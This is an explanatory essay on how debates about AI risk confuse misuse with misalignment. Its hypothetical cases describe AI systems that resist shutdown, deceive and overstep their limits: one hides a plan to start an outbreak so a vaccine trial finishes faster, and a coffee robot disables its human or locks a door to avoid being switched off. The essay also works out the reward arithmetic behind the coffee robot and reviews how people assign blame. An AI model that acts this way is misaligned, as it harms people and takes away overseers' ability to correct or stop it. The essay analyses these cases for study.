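# How public debates about AI risk confuse misuse with misalignment

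## The two risks that "AI risk" can name

"AI risk" is a general term for harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, and writers apply it to at least two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. Either could in principle be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In public debates, proponents argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk and critics argue that this risk is small, misdescribed or overstated, but the two sides may mean different dangers by "AI risk".

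Two imagined disasters show the difference. In the first, a group that wants to kill as many people as possible orders an AI system to design a pathogen. The system complies, the group releases the pathogen, and ten million people die. In the second, a drug company asks an AI system to get a new vaccine through its trials as fast as possible. Nobody at the company wishes anyone harm. But vaccine trials finish sooner when the disease is spreading, so the system orders the pathogen from a contract laboratory and arranges an outbreak. It hides the plan from the staff, who would have stopped it, and the outbreak also kills ten million people.

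### The intent test

Both stories have the same death toll and could involve the same pathogen. The intent test distinguishes them by whether the people who built or ran the system wanted the harmful outcome. The group with the pathogen wanted the deaths, so its case is misuse, even if the company that built the system is horrified. In the vaccine case, nobody wanted the deaths, and the system took a course of action that neither its developers nor its operators intended. That unintended course of action is what makes the case misalignment, since ordinary blunders also cause plenty of unwanted harm.

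In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020), who writes for the research project AI Impacts, distinguished the two risks by whose values the outcome serves. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome, while in misalignment the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. Grace's third category, accident, covers outcomes that those in power did not want and that came about through error. Grace set out the three categories in order to cast doubt on their usefulness for concrete scenarios. This version can cause trouble in a debate because it attributes wants to a machine, which a critic may refuse to accept. The intent test avoids this problem because it depends only on what the people wanted.

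The researcher Steven Byrnes made much the same point in the comments on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Byrnes described two cases in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks, kills every human. In the first case, the people who turned it on wanted that to happen, and in the second they did not. Byrnes expected the objection that nobody is talking about the first case, and replied that newcomers very often assume it is the one being discussed. The second case strikes them as "weird sci-fi stuff", and in Byrnes's experience they keep assuming the first even after many corrections. This is one person's impression, though Byrnes has had to explain the point many times.

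Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the distinction was useful in hardly any situation, and also asked whether people "intend" an outcome only if they sought it, or also if they could foresee it. The intent test uses the narrower meaning. Under it, a company that releases a system it knows to be dangerous, and then loses control of it, did not intend the result. The company may still be reckless and may deserve most of the blame.

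Much of the older literature uses "accident" where newer work uses "misalignment", and researchers have argued over the word. Krueger objected that it absolves developers by implying that nobody could have known better. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, thought it implied nearly the opposite, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Byrnes said that someone can cause an accident by driving with their eyes closed. The disagreement is partly about English usage, but "accident" also suggests a single mishap, which poorly describes a system that pursues a plan and conceals it.

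Part of the usual explanation for why a system with a harmless task would do this is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. For example, money and computing power would help a system finish a vaccine, prove theorems or sell shoes, and no system will achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a new one. So a system that plans ahead well enough has a reason to gather resources and prevent interference, whatever its task and without any hatred of people. The concealment in the vaccine story is an example. The claim doesn't settle how far a particular trained system will act on such reasons, and proponents and critics disagree about this.

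### Four areas of risk

The categories of misuse and misalignment leave out a good deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Google DeepMind approaches harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. It distinguishes four areas and names a main driver for each.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
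| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

The paper's example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut by overloading it.

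Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from a mistake by whether the system acts "knowingly", and they use that word broadly. It covers a model that follows a bias learned in training by something like instinct, and one that training has led to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. A system can therefore be misaligned, in their sense, without hiding anything.

Their definition of misuse is narrower than the intent test in that it requires the user to act against the developer's wishes. Read literally, it leaves out a government that builds and uses its own system to hunt down dissidents. By the intent test this is clearly misuse, since the people who built and ran the system wanted the harm. The narrower definition makes sense for a company planning its own defenses, but a debate about the dangers of AI in general needs the wider one.

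Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because different risks need different countermeasures, though they note that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. The two disasters show why the sorting is useful. A developer can guard against the group with the pathogen by training the model to refuse such requests, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, watching for suspicious use and protecting the model from theft. Apart from the monitoring, very little of this would have helped with the vaccine, because the drug company was a legitimate customer with a respectable request and would have passed any vetting. For such cases, Shah and colleagues propose better human oversight during training, assisted by AI systems, so that the model does not acquire the wrong goals. As a second line of defense, they would limit the finished system's access and monitor it constantly, much as a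 security department treats an employee it does not trust.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* largely sets aside mistakes and structural risks. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well against mistakes, and the paper's authors expect it to work about as well against mistakes made by AI systems. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can do little to create.

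Progress against one risk can add to the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. In the two stories, a system that reliably does what its operators want would never have arranged the outbreak, but it would have designed the pathogen on request. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods that don't raise the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but they argue that many of the methods in use plausibly do raise it. If they are right, showing that AI systems will follow orders answers the worry about misalignment but, if anything, strengthens the worry about misuse.

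### Where "structural" comes from

The term "structural risk" covers harm that arises from competition, incentives or many interacting parties, with no single party intending it. It goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the legal and security site Lawfare. They observed that most people in the field already divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, although the chain of causes is often much longer.

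Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe even though nobody misused them and they ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its ability to strike back and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system.

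They also showed that an apparent accident can have structural causes. A self-driving Uber car killed a person in early 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

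This suggests a rough test for structural risk, which is whether the danger would be much the same if any one person or system had behaved differently. The definition that Shah and colleagues adopted six years later builds on the same idea, and Allan Dafoe is an author of both works. Public debates often overlook structural risk because it fits neither of the other two categories. A proponent who describes a race between companies or states is not claiming that anyone wants a disaster or that a machine will act against its makers.

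### Three senses of "AI risk"

The people most worried about AI often used "AI risk" to mean one particular danger, although the phrase ought to cover many. Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, separated three uses of the phrase. In the first, *an* AI risk is any single danger from AI. Sharkey listed accidents, deliberate misuse, and harm from the intended use of AI when society fails to coordinate, such as mass unemployment through automation. In the second, "AI risk" means some amount of danger from AI, whatever its source. In the third, which Sharkey considered inaccurate, it means specifically the risk of a catastrophic AI accident, which is roughly what is now called catastrophic misalignment.

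The third use applies the name of the whole list to one item on it. Sharkey found examples in publications from several of the main organizations in the field, including the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Sharkey gave examples rather than a count, and added that accurate uses were more common. The shorthand is understandable because it is brief and, for someone who believes that nearly all of the danger lies in catastrophic accidents, almost accurate. It does no harm within a group that shares this belief.

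Outsiders do not share the belief, and Sharkey was concerned about two groups of them. Well-informed skeptics may worry about biased algorithms or self-driving cars and still deny that they worry about "AI risk", so the two camps appear to disagree about more than they do. Newcomers cannot tell from the phrase how the harm would come about, so they assume whatever they already have in mind, which may be a malicious machine from a film or, as Byrnes found, a malicious person with a powerful tool. The result can be what logicians call equivocation, where an argument uses one expression in two senses and the conclusion therefore does not follow.

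Sharkey's remedy was the term "AI accidents", which rules out malice and covers everything from a car crash to the loss of control over a very powerful system. One reader replied that this would only replace one confusion with another. People would agree that accidents are worth preventing while thinking of self-driving cars, and campaigners would then count them as supporters of work on superintelligence. This objection has force, because people can accept a broad term while having different risks in mind.

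### The extinction statement of 2023

The best-known public declaration on AI risk is an example of this. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

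The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* does not identify what would cause "extinction from AI." The phrase fits both a pathogen that terrorists design with an AI system's help and an AI system that escapes human control. The statement's comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war do not settle which is meant, since people wage nuclear war on purpose and most pandemics start unintentionally. Its short preamble refers to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks" but does not list them.

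The omission was deliberate. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the *New York Times* that the sentence had 22 words and more than 350 signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. Hendrycks openly acknowledged the variety of risks. According to Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, he wrote to another news outlet of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI" and included AI-designed bioweapons, a form of misuse, among them. In the press release, he also said that future AIs could possibly threaten human existence. Roose began his explanation of the fears behind the letter with propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs, and added that researchers sometimes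 stop short of explaining how larger disruptions would happen.

At least one signatory had not meant to endorse the claim about extinction. Two days after the statement appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison, meaning that AI deserves about as much effort as future pandemics do, and had been thinking of his own recent talk about "misaligned incentives and hacking". The incentives in that phrase belong to people and institutions, so despite the word "misaligned", his worry was partly structural and partly about misuse.

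The statement showed, as Hendrycks wanted, that concern about severe risks from AI extended well beyond a handful of people. It is much weaker evidence of what the signatories feared. Proponents who cite it to show that leading scientists expect misaligned systems to kill everyone are claiming more than the signatories agreed to. Critics also read too much into the signatures when they treat a good argument against the risk from misaligned systems as a refutation of everyone on the list.

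## How an argument slides from one meaning to the other

An argument about AI risk can pass from misuse to misalignment without anyone noticing, because the words stay the same. This fallacy is called equivocation. Hansen (2024) illustrates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* with an argument that death must be happiness, since both are "the end of life". The phrase means the point at which life stops when it describes death, but life's purpose when it describes happiness. Each premise is reasonable in its own sense, but they don't support the conclusion because the senses differ.

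A proponent might argue that AI risk is real because terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, then define AI risk as the danger of machines escaping human control and conclude that this danger is real. A critic can make the opposite mistake by defining AI risk as the idea that machines will turn on us, denying that they will, and concluding that there is no AI risk and so no need to keep pathogen-design tools away from terrorists.

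Equivocation is easy to confuse with a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to refute. Suppose a proponent says that a system with a harmless task might resist being switched off, and a critic answers that computers will never hate us. The critic has attacked a claim the proponent did not make, and the proponent can restate the original one. Equivocation does not require an opponent, because people can equivocate in their own reasoning and mislead themselves.

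In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker makes an attractive claim that is hard to defend, then switches to a dull but safe one when challenged. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the tactic after a type of medieval castle, whose owners lived on the pleasant land of the bailey and fled to a stone tower, the motte, when raiders came. For example, a proponent might say that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, fall back under questioning on the claim that criminals could misuse AI, and return to the first claim once the questioner has left. The retreat shows that the speaker did not defend the claim about superintelligence, but critics still have to answer the arguments other people have given for it. The diagnosis is therefore not fatal to the claim here, although Shackel thought it was invariably fatal to a doctrine.

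The two sides may also disagree without either reasoning badly. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) describes a merely verbal dispute as one in which the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only about words. In its best-known example, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The answer depends on what "go round" means, and once they see this they have nothing left to argue about. Similarly, one speaker may call AI risk serious and another call it science fiction, although both expect criminals to misuse AI and neither expects a system to escape control.

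Most public disagreements about AI are probably what Chalmers calls partly verbal. The speakers mean different things by "AI risk", and they also disagree about how likely misalignment is. Defining the term would not end such a dispute, but it would show the speakers what they disagree about. Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too, when people accept the same sentence in different senses. Some signatories of the 2023 extinction statement seem to have done this.

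### The noun and the grammatical subject

Confusing the senses of "AI risk" that Sharkey separated can make people seem to disagree about probabilities when they don't. If a moderator asks two panelists how large AI risk is, one may add up the chances of every kind of AI disaster while the other counts only loss of control. The first will probably give the higher number even if they agree on the probability of each danger.

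"AI could kill us" is also ambiguous because English allows a tool to be the subject of a sentence. "John opened the door with the key" and "the key opened the door" can describe the same event. Likewise, "AI killed ten million people" would be true whether terrorists had ordered the pathogen or a system had arranged an outbreak to speed up a vaccine trial. People know that a key has no goals, so they assume someone used it. They can't tell as easily from what they know about AI whether someone used it or it pursued a goal of its own.

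*What Makes an Agent an Agent?* (2025) reports an experiment on how much grammar contributes to making something seem like an agent. In the experiment, 93 people rated Italian sentences in which a tool was either the subject or part of a prepositional phrase, like "with the key". Some of the qualities typical of an agent depended on the word's position in the sentence, while others depended on its meaning and on general knowledge. The sentences were not about AI, but the result suggests that making "AI" the subject of a sentence can make it seem somewhat more like an agent, even if the writer didn't intend that.

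Sentence structure can also affect blame. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) compared differently worded accounts of the same accidents. In one example, a Mrs. Smith reaches for a napkin. One version says she "toppled the candle" and set fire to the tablecloth, and the other says "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth caught fire. Readers of the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more money. According to FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Tonković and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in English but got mixed results in Croatian. The effect concerns a human agent, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Still, "AI could kill us" and "terrorists could kill us with AI" may well lead readers to blame different parties for the same attack.

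Headlines tend to use the wording that makes AI seem like a person. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduces a measure of how far a text treats a technology as human, and reports higher scores for news headlines than for research paper abstracts. The verbs most typical of high-scoring headlines included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool", while those most typical of low-scoring headlines included "develop", "use" and "build".

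### "Aligned with whom?"

If the aim of alignment is to make AI do what we want, someone may ask who "we" are, and that question sounds like an objection to alignment research. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, treated it as one shortly before the British AI safety summit of 2023. The article defined alignment as making sure that the behavior of AI systems "matches what we want and what we expect". It then argued that this was too narrow a way to think about safety, because people are likely to use advanced AI for authoritarian surveillance and social manipulation, and because technologists should not decide which values count.

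The two halves of this argument concern different problems. Misalignment concerns whether anyone can get a powerful system to do what its operators intend. Who those operators are and whether their intentions are good is largely a question of misuse and political power. That question matters most if operators can control the system. If nobody can, a dictator will not get the surveillance state he wanted, and the public will not get a system that follows its democratically chosen values.

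The critic has a fair point, however, because researchers use "alignment" in more than one sense. Some mean that a system follows its operators' intentions, and others that it acts on good or widely shared values. "With whom?" is a natural question about the wider sense, and anyone who promises AI aligned with "human values" should have an answer. The article in The Conversation also acknowledged that alignment research might be useful, and its main complaint was about priorities. The mistake is to treat the question as a reason to think that systems won't escape control.

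A more recent case began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Geudens (2026) replied in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* that almost nobody asks who gets to decide which human values AI should follow. Geudens pointed out that the American military had already struck targets in the Middle East that it had identified using Project Maven, a machine-learning program.

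The people who ran Maven wanted those targets hit, so the example is evidence about deliberate use, not about whether a superintelligent system would obey anyone. It is relevant to Coxon's remedy, because he had suggested a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, and a government would have to enforce it. Geudens also addressed Coxon's claim itself, objecting that Coxon never explained how very powerful systems would come to kill everybody.

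### The remedy

People can also slide from one risk to the other when they propose a safeguard. A kill switch protects against a system that acts against its operators, provided the system cannot stop them from using the switch, but it does not protect against operators who are pleased with what the system is doing. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could cut off a terrorist's access, but could not switch off a copy the terrorist had downloaded.

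A safeguard against misuse does not necessarily protect against misalignment, either. In the vaccine story, training the system to refuse dangerous requests would have done little. If a journalist asks what would stop a system from escaping and a company's spokesperson describes how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, the spokesperson has answered a question about misuse instead of the journalist's question about misalignment.

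### A worked example from Axios

On September 9, 2026, just after Coxon's warning, the news site Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a short guide to such fears. It is worth analyzing because its writer separates the two risks near the beginning and later conflates them. The main passages concern the following risks, in order.

| Passage | Risk |
|---|---|
| Researchers acknowledge a chance of "AI killing off humanity" | Not specified |
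| Researchers warn that "rogue versions" of superintelligent AI could destroy humanity | Misalignment |
| The two broad paths are humans weaponizing AI and humans losing control of it | Both, kept apart |
| AI makes it easier for "bad actors" to create weapons | Misuse |
| Rogue systems attack infrastructure and evade oversight | Misalignment |
| A rogue AI develops biological or chemical weapons "for nefarious actors" | Both, run together |
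| An AI that improves itself is misaligned with human goals | Misalignment |
| Experts estimate p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe | Not specified |
| Doomsday isn't possible yet, because today's systems cannot escape human control | Misalignment |
| Kill switches could stop rogue agents | Misalignment |
| The research organization RAND lists nine ways to stop people from making bioweapons with AI | Misuse |
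| Investors and competitors push companies to build fast | Structural risk |
| Freely available models could help "bad actors" | Misuse |

The oddest of Axios's examples is the rogue AI that makes weapons for nefarious actors. Perhaps the writer imagined a system that has slipped its developer's safeguards and obeys a terrorist, which would be misuse. Or the system might have its own plans and supply terrorists because they are useful to it, which would be misalignment, with the terrorists as accomplices. Axios did not explain why a system that evades human control would work for anyone, and the other examples in the same sentence, a cyberattack and a seizure of power, involve no human client.

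Axios asked whether doomsday was possible yet and answered that it was not, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. That finding covers only loss of control, which is one of the two paths to catastrophe. A reader could conclude that a catastrophe from AI-designed weapons is also impossible for now, but Axios gave no evidence about that.

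Estimates of p(doom) have a similar problem. They range from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent to the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios warned readers that some people mean human extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society, but it did not warn them that people may also have different causes in mind. Part of the spread may therefore come from people using the word differently, though hardly all of it.

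The article does not equivocate in the strict sense, because it draws no conclusion that depends on mixing misuse and misalignment. It also distinguishes the two more clearly than the 2023 extinction statement did. But it lists kill switches and bioweapon controls together as ways to prevent a catastrophe, without indicating that they protect against different things.

### A substitution check

A reader can test whether an argument depends on the ambiguity by replacing "AI risk" throughout with "the danger from a system that does what its operators wanted" and seeing whether the argument still works. The reader can then repeat the test on the original argument, using "the danger from a system that does what its operators did not want".

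Philosophers have used similar tests. Shackel took a passage in which Michel Foucault made striking claims about truth and replaced the word "truth" with Foucault's own definition, a system of procedures for producing statements. The claims became true but mundane. Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and asking whether the parties can still state a disagreement. If they dispute what something is, each side's definition can get its own label, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂".

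The proponent's argument at the start of this section equivocates, because it works only if "AI risk" changes meaning between the premises. If the term means a system that does what its operators wanted, the pathogen example supports the first premise, but the second is false, because an obedient system has not escaped anyone's control. If it means a system that does what its operators did not want, the second premise is roughly right, but the pathogen example no longer supports the first, because the system did what the terrorists wanted.

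If an argument works only when "AI risk" is replaced with "misuse," or only when it is replaced with "misalignment," it is about that one risk and only needs a clearer label. Some arguments work with either replacement, such as "we should slow AI development because AI risk is growing faster than our defenses," but each version requires separate evidence.

The check is also useful for single sentences. A rogue system in the Axios article would be one that does what its operators did not want, so a reader has to ask whether the "nefarious actors" are its operators. Replacing "aligned" in "aligned with whom?" gives something like "the system does what its operators wanted, but who are they?" That question is sensible once someone has solved the problem of control, but it isn't a reason to think the problem isn't real.

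The check can fail in cases of structural risk. Suppose two countries each order an AI system to win a war, both systems obey, and the fighting kills everyone. The check suggests misuse because each system did what its operators wanted, but neither country wanted everyone to die. In such a case it is better to use the intent test and ask directly whether the people involved wanted the harm. Even then, people's intentions are often incomplete, as Krueger pointed out when discussing a similar war.

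### Why listeners may hear misuse

If a speaker doesn't say what would cause the harm, listeners have to assume a cause. The newcomers Byrnes kept correcting assumed misuse. In the comments on Krueger's post, he called this an "extraordinarily strong prior", meaning a firm expectation that people bring to the conversation. This is one researcher's experience, and the people who talk to him about AI are not a random sample.

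People who take a warning about misalignment as one about misuse may even be trying to be fair. If misalignment sounds to them like science fiction, as Byrnes thought, misuse will seem the more plausible reading, and it is normal to choose the plausible reading of someone's words. People also have long experience of criminals and governments using new tools to do harm, and almost no experience of tools that make plans.

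Experiments on blame show that people can hold a machine responsible when a story makes its role clear. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked the system to make money and it chose hacking itself, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The ratings hardly changed in a third version, in which the AI also chose the goal, as part of a plan to gain power.

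These participants easily told misuse from misalignment, but the stories made clear who had chosen the harmful means, which the sentence "AI could kill us all" does not. They were also judging fiction about stolen money, and did not have to believe that anything like it would happen.

Another result from Carro and Lagnado may help explain why people think of a human culprit first. They reversed the roles, so that the AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out. Participants again blamed the person more, with scores of about 87 for the person and 57 for the AI. So when both knowingly took part, the human got more blame whether giving the order or following it, perhaps because participants thought the AI was less free to refuse. In a further experiment, the researchers added a developer who had neglected safety testing or ignored its results. Participants judged the developer an important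 cause of the theft, which reduced the user's share of responsibility but hardly changed the AI's.

Other studies don't show a consistent preference for blaming humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews research in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and an experiment in which a human, a group and an AI-driven robot got roughly similar blame for the same conduct. It concludes that whether people blame the machine more or less depends on the comparison. In all of these studies, participants judged who was to blame for an event they had just read about, whereas Byrnes's listeners had to imagine the event themselves. To test his impression directly, researchers could give people only the sentence "AI could kill us all" and ask them to describe what happens.

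## The reply "we simply won't build it that way"

Some critics understand that a warning is about misalignment and answer it directly. They say engineers decide what a machine is for, so nobody will build one that hurts people in pursuit of a harmless task. Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of this reply in a 2019 Facebook argument among leading AI researchers, and he was still making it in October 2026.

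### The Facebook exchange of 2019

The argument began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published in Scientific American on September 26, 2019. They argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They said AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They still listed "weaponization by bad actors" among the real risks of AI.

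Steven Pinker had separated intelligence from ambition before them. In *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he traced the fear of a "Robopocalypse" to an idea of intelligence that owes more to "a Nietzschean will to power" than to modern science. But even if evolution explains why animals try to survive, something else could make a machine behave similarly.

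A commenter named Elliot Olds raised this objection when LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, in a thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Olds wrote that people who worry about AI seeking power do not assume any instinct. An AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it could then no longer trade. This is instrumental convergence, and Olds had never seen LeCun address it directly.

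Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined in with a simpler case, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a nearby human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to reach this plan, and he called the point "a simple mathematical observation".

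When Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun for a response, LeCun wrote that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world", where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He pointed out that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also said its designers would include safeguard terms in the objective to penalize harmful behavior, and would be able to add new terms when they discovered a problem. If all this failed, he wrote, even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and people could build a second AI to neutralize it.

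Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best plan. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one would have endless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that switching off the human was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

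LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values. She accepted that alignment was still a research challenge, but found it odd to imagine engineers building a robot that could kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. Another participant, Richard Mallah, replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that people have strong motives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

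Russell's own answer to Rossi was "That's what we are doing, all the time." His first example was social media software that maximizes clickthrough, roughly how often users click on what it shows them. Another was photo-labeling software that minimizes its total number of errors. He mentioned Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer. Google's photo app had labeled Alciné and a friend as gorillas. If the objective only counts errors, that error counts no more than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

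LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the exchange. Russell wrote "QED" because he thought this proved his point. In his view, Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, but had still put it into a system that reached billions of people.

The episode partly supports both men. Russell said people would choose harmful objectives without wanting the harm, and Facebook's engineers did. They later changed the objective, as LeCun said people would. Whose case is stronger depends on how much damage the old objective did before they replaced it, which nobody in the thread tried to estimate.

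Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ mainly about how much safety is enough. LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the alignment problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. Bengio also raised a different worry, that people might unleash dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. LeCun thought he and Russell agreed on some points, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify. Bengio replied that smarter agents find it easier to exploit flaws in their objectives, and that powerful agents' mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react.

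### The coffee robot in numbers

Some simple figures, which are not Russell's, show what his example depends on. Suppose that fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, failing to fetch it earns 0, and the human will switch the robot off along the way with probability 0.01. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it first disables the human, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore disable the human, even though the gain is only 0.01.

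LeCun's remedy was a safeguard term. If the term subtracts 0.5 for disabling the human, that plan scores only 0.5, and the robot does better to leave the human alone. Any penalty above 0.01 would be enough. But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the human from reaching the switch. If the designers did not think of this, locking the door carries no penalty and scores 1. Even a lock that keeps the human out only half the time would raise the robot's expected score.

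| What the robot does | Chance of shutdown | Penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human, with no safeguard term | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disables the human, with a safeguard term | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Locks the door | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Locks the door with an unreliable lock | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 |

A penalty can also be too small. Suppose the human sees the robot about to do some damage and is 60 percent likely to switch it off. The robot's expected reward is 0.4 if it leaves the human alone and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it disables the human, so the safeguard fails just when the human most needs the switch. The designers could prevent this by raising the penalty above 1, the most the coffee is ever worth, but the door would still be unguarded.

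They could use a broader rule that penalizes anything that makes a shutdown less likely. They would then need a definition that includes locking the door but excludes walking quickly, even though walking quickly also gives the human less time to reach the switch. Or they could give the robot a reward of 1 for a shutdown as well, so that it gains nothing by preventing one. But if the effort of fetching the coffee subtracts 0.02 from the reward, a successful trip yields 0.98 and an immediate shutdown yields 1. The robot would then have a reason to provoke the human into switching it off.

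Some of the objections in the thread hold up well in this model. If disabling the human carries a 2 percent chance that other people will retaliate and stop the robot, that plan has an expected reward of 0.98, and the robot should leave the human alone, as Zador said. The threat of retaliation protects people only as long as they can retaliate, and locking a door is less likely to provoke them. LeCun was right that the robot gains nothing by surviving after the coffee has arrived. Olds's stock-trading system does gain by surviving, because it can make more money every day it keeps running.

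Russell's preferred solution was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the human reaches for the switch only when the trip would end badly, say because the robot is about to scald a child, and that outcome has a reward of −1. Disabling the human now has an expected reward of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, while leaving the human alone still has an expected reward of 0.99. The robot does better to allow the shutdown because the human's decision is evidence about whether the trip is a good idea, and nobody has to list the forbidden actions. The result depends on people using the switch sensibly and on a reward that reflects what they really want, and specifying such a reward is a large part of the original problem.

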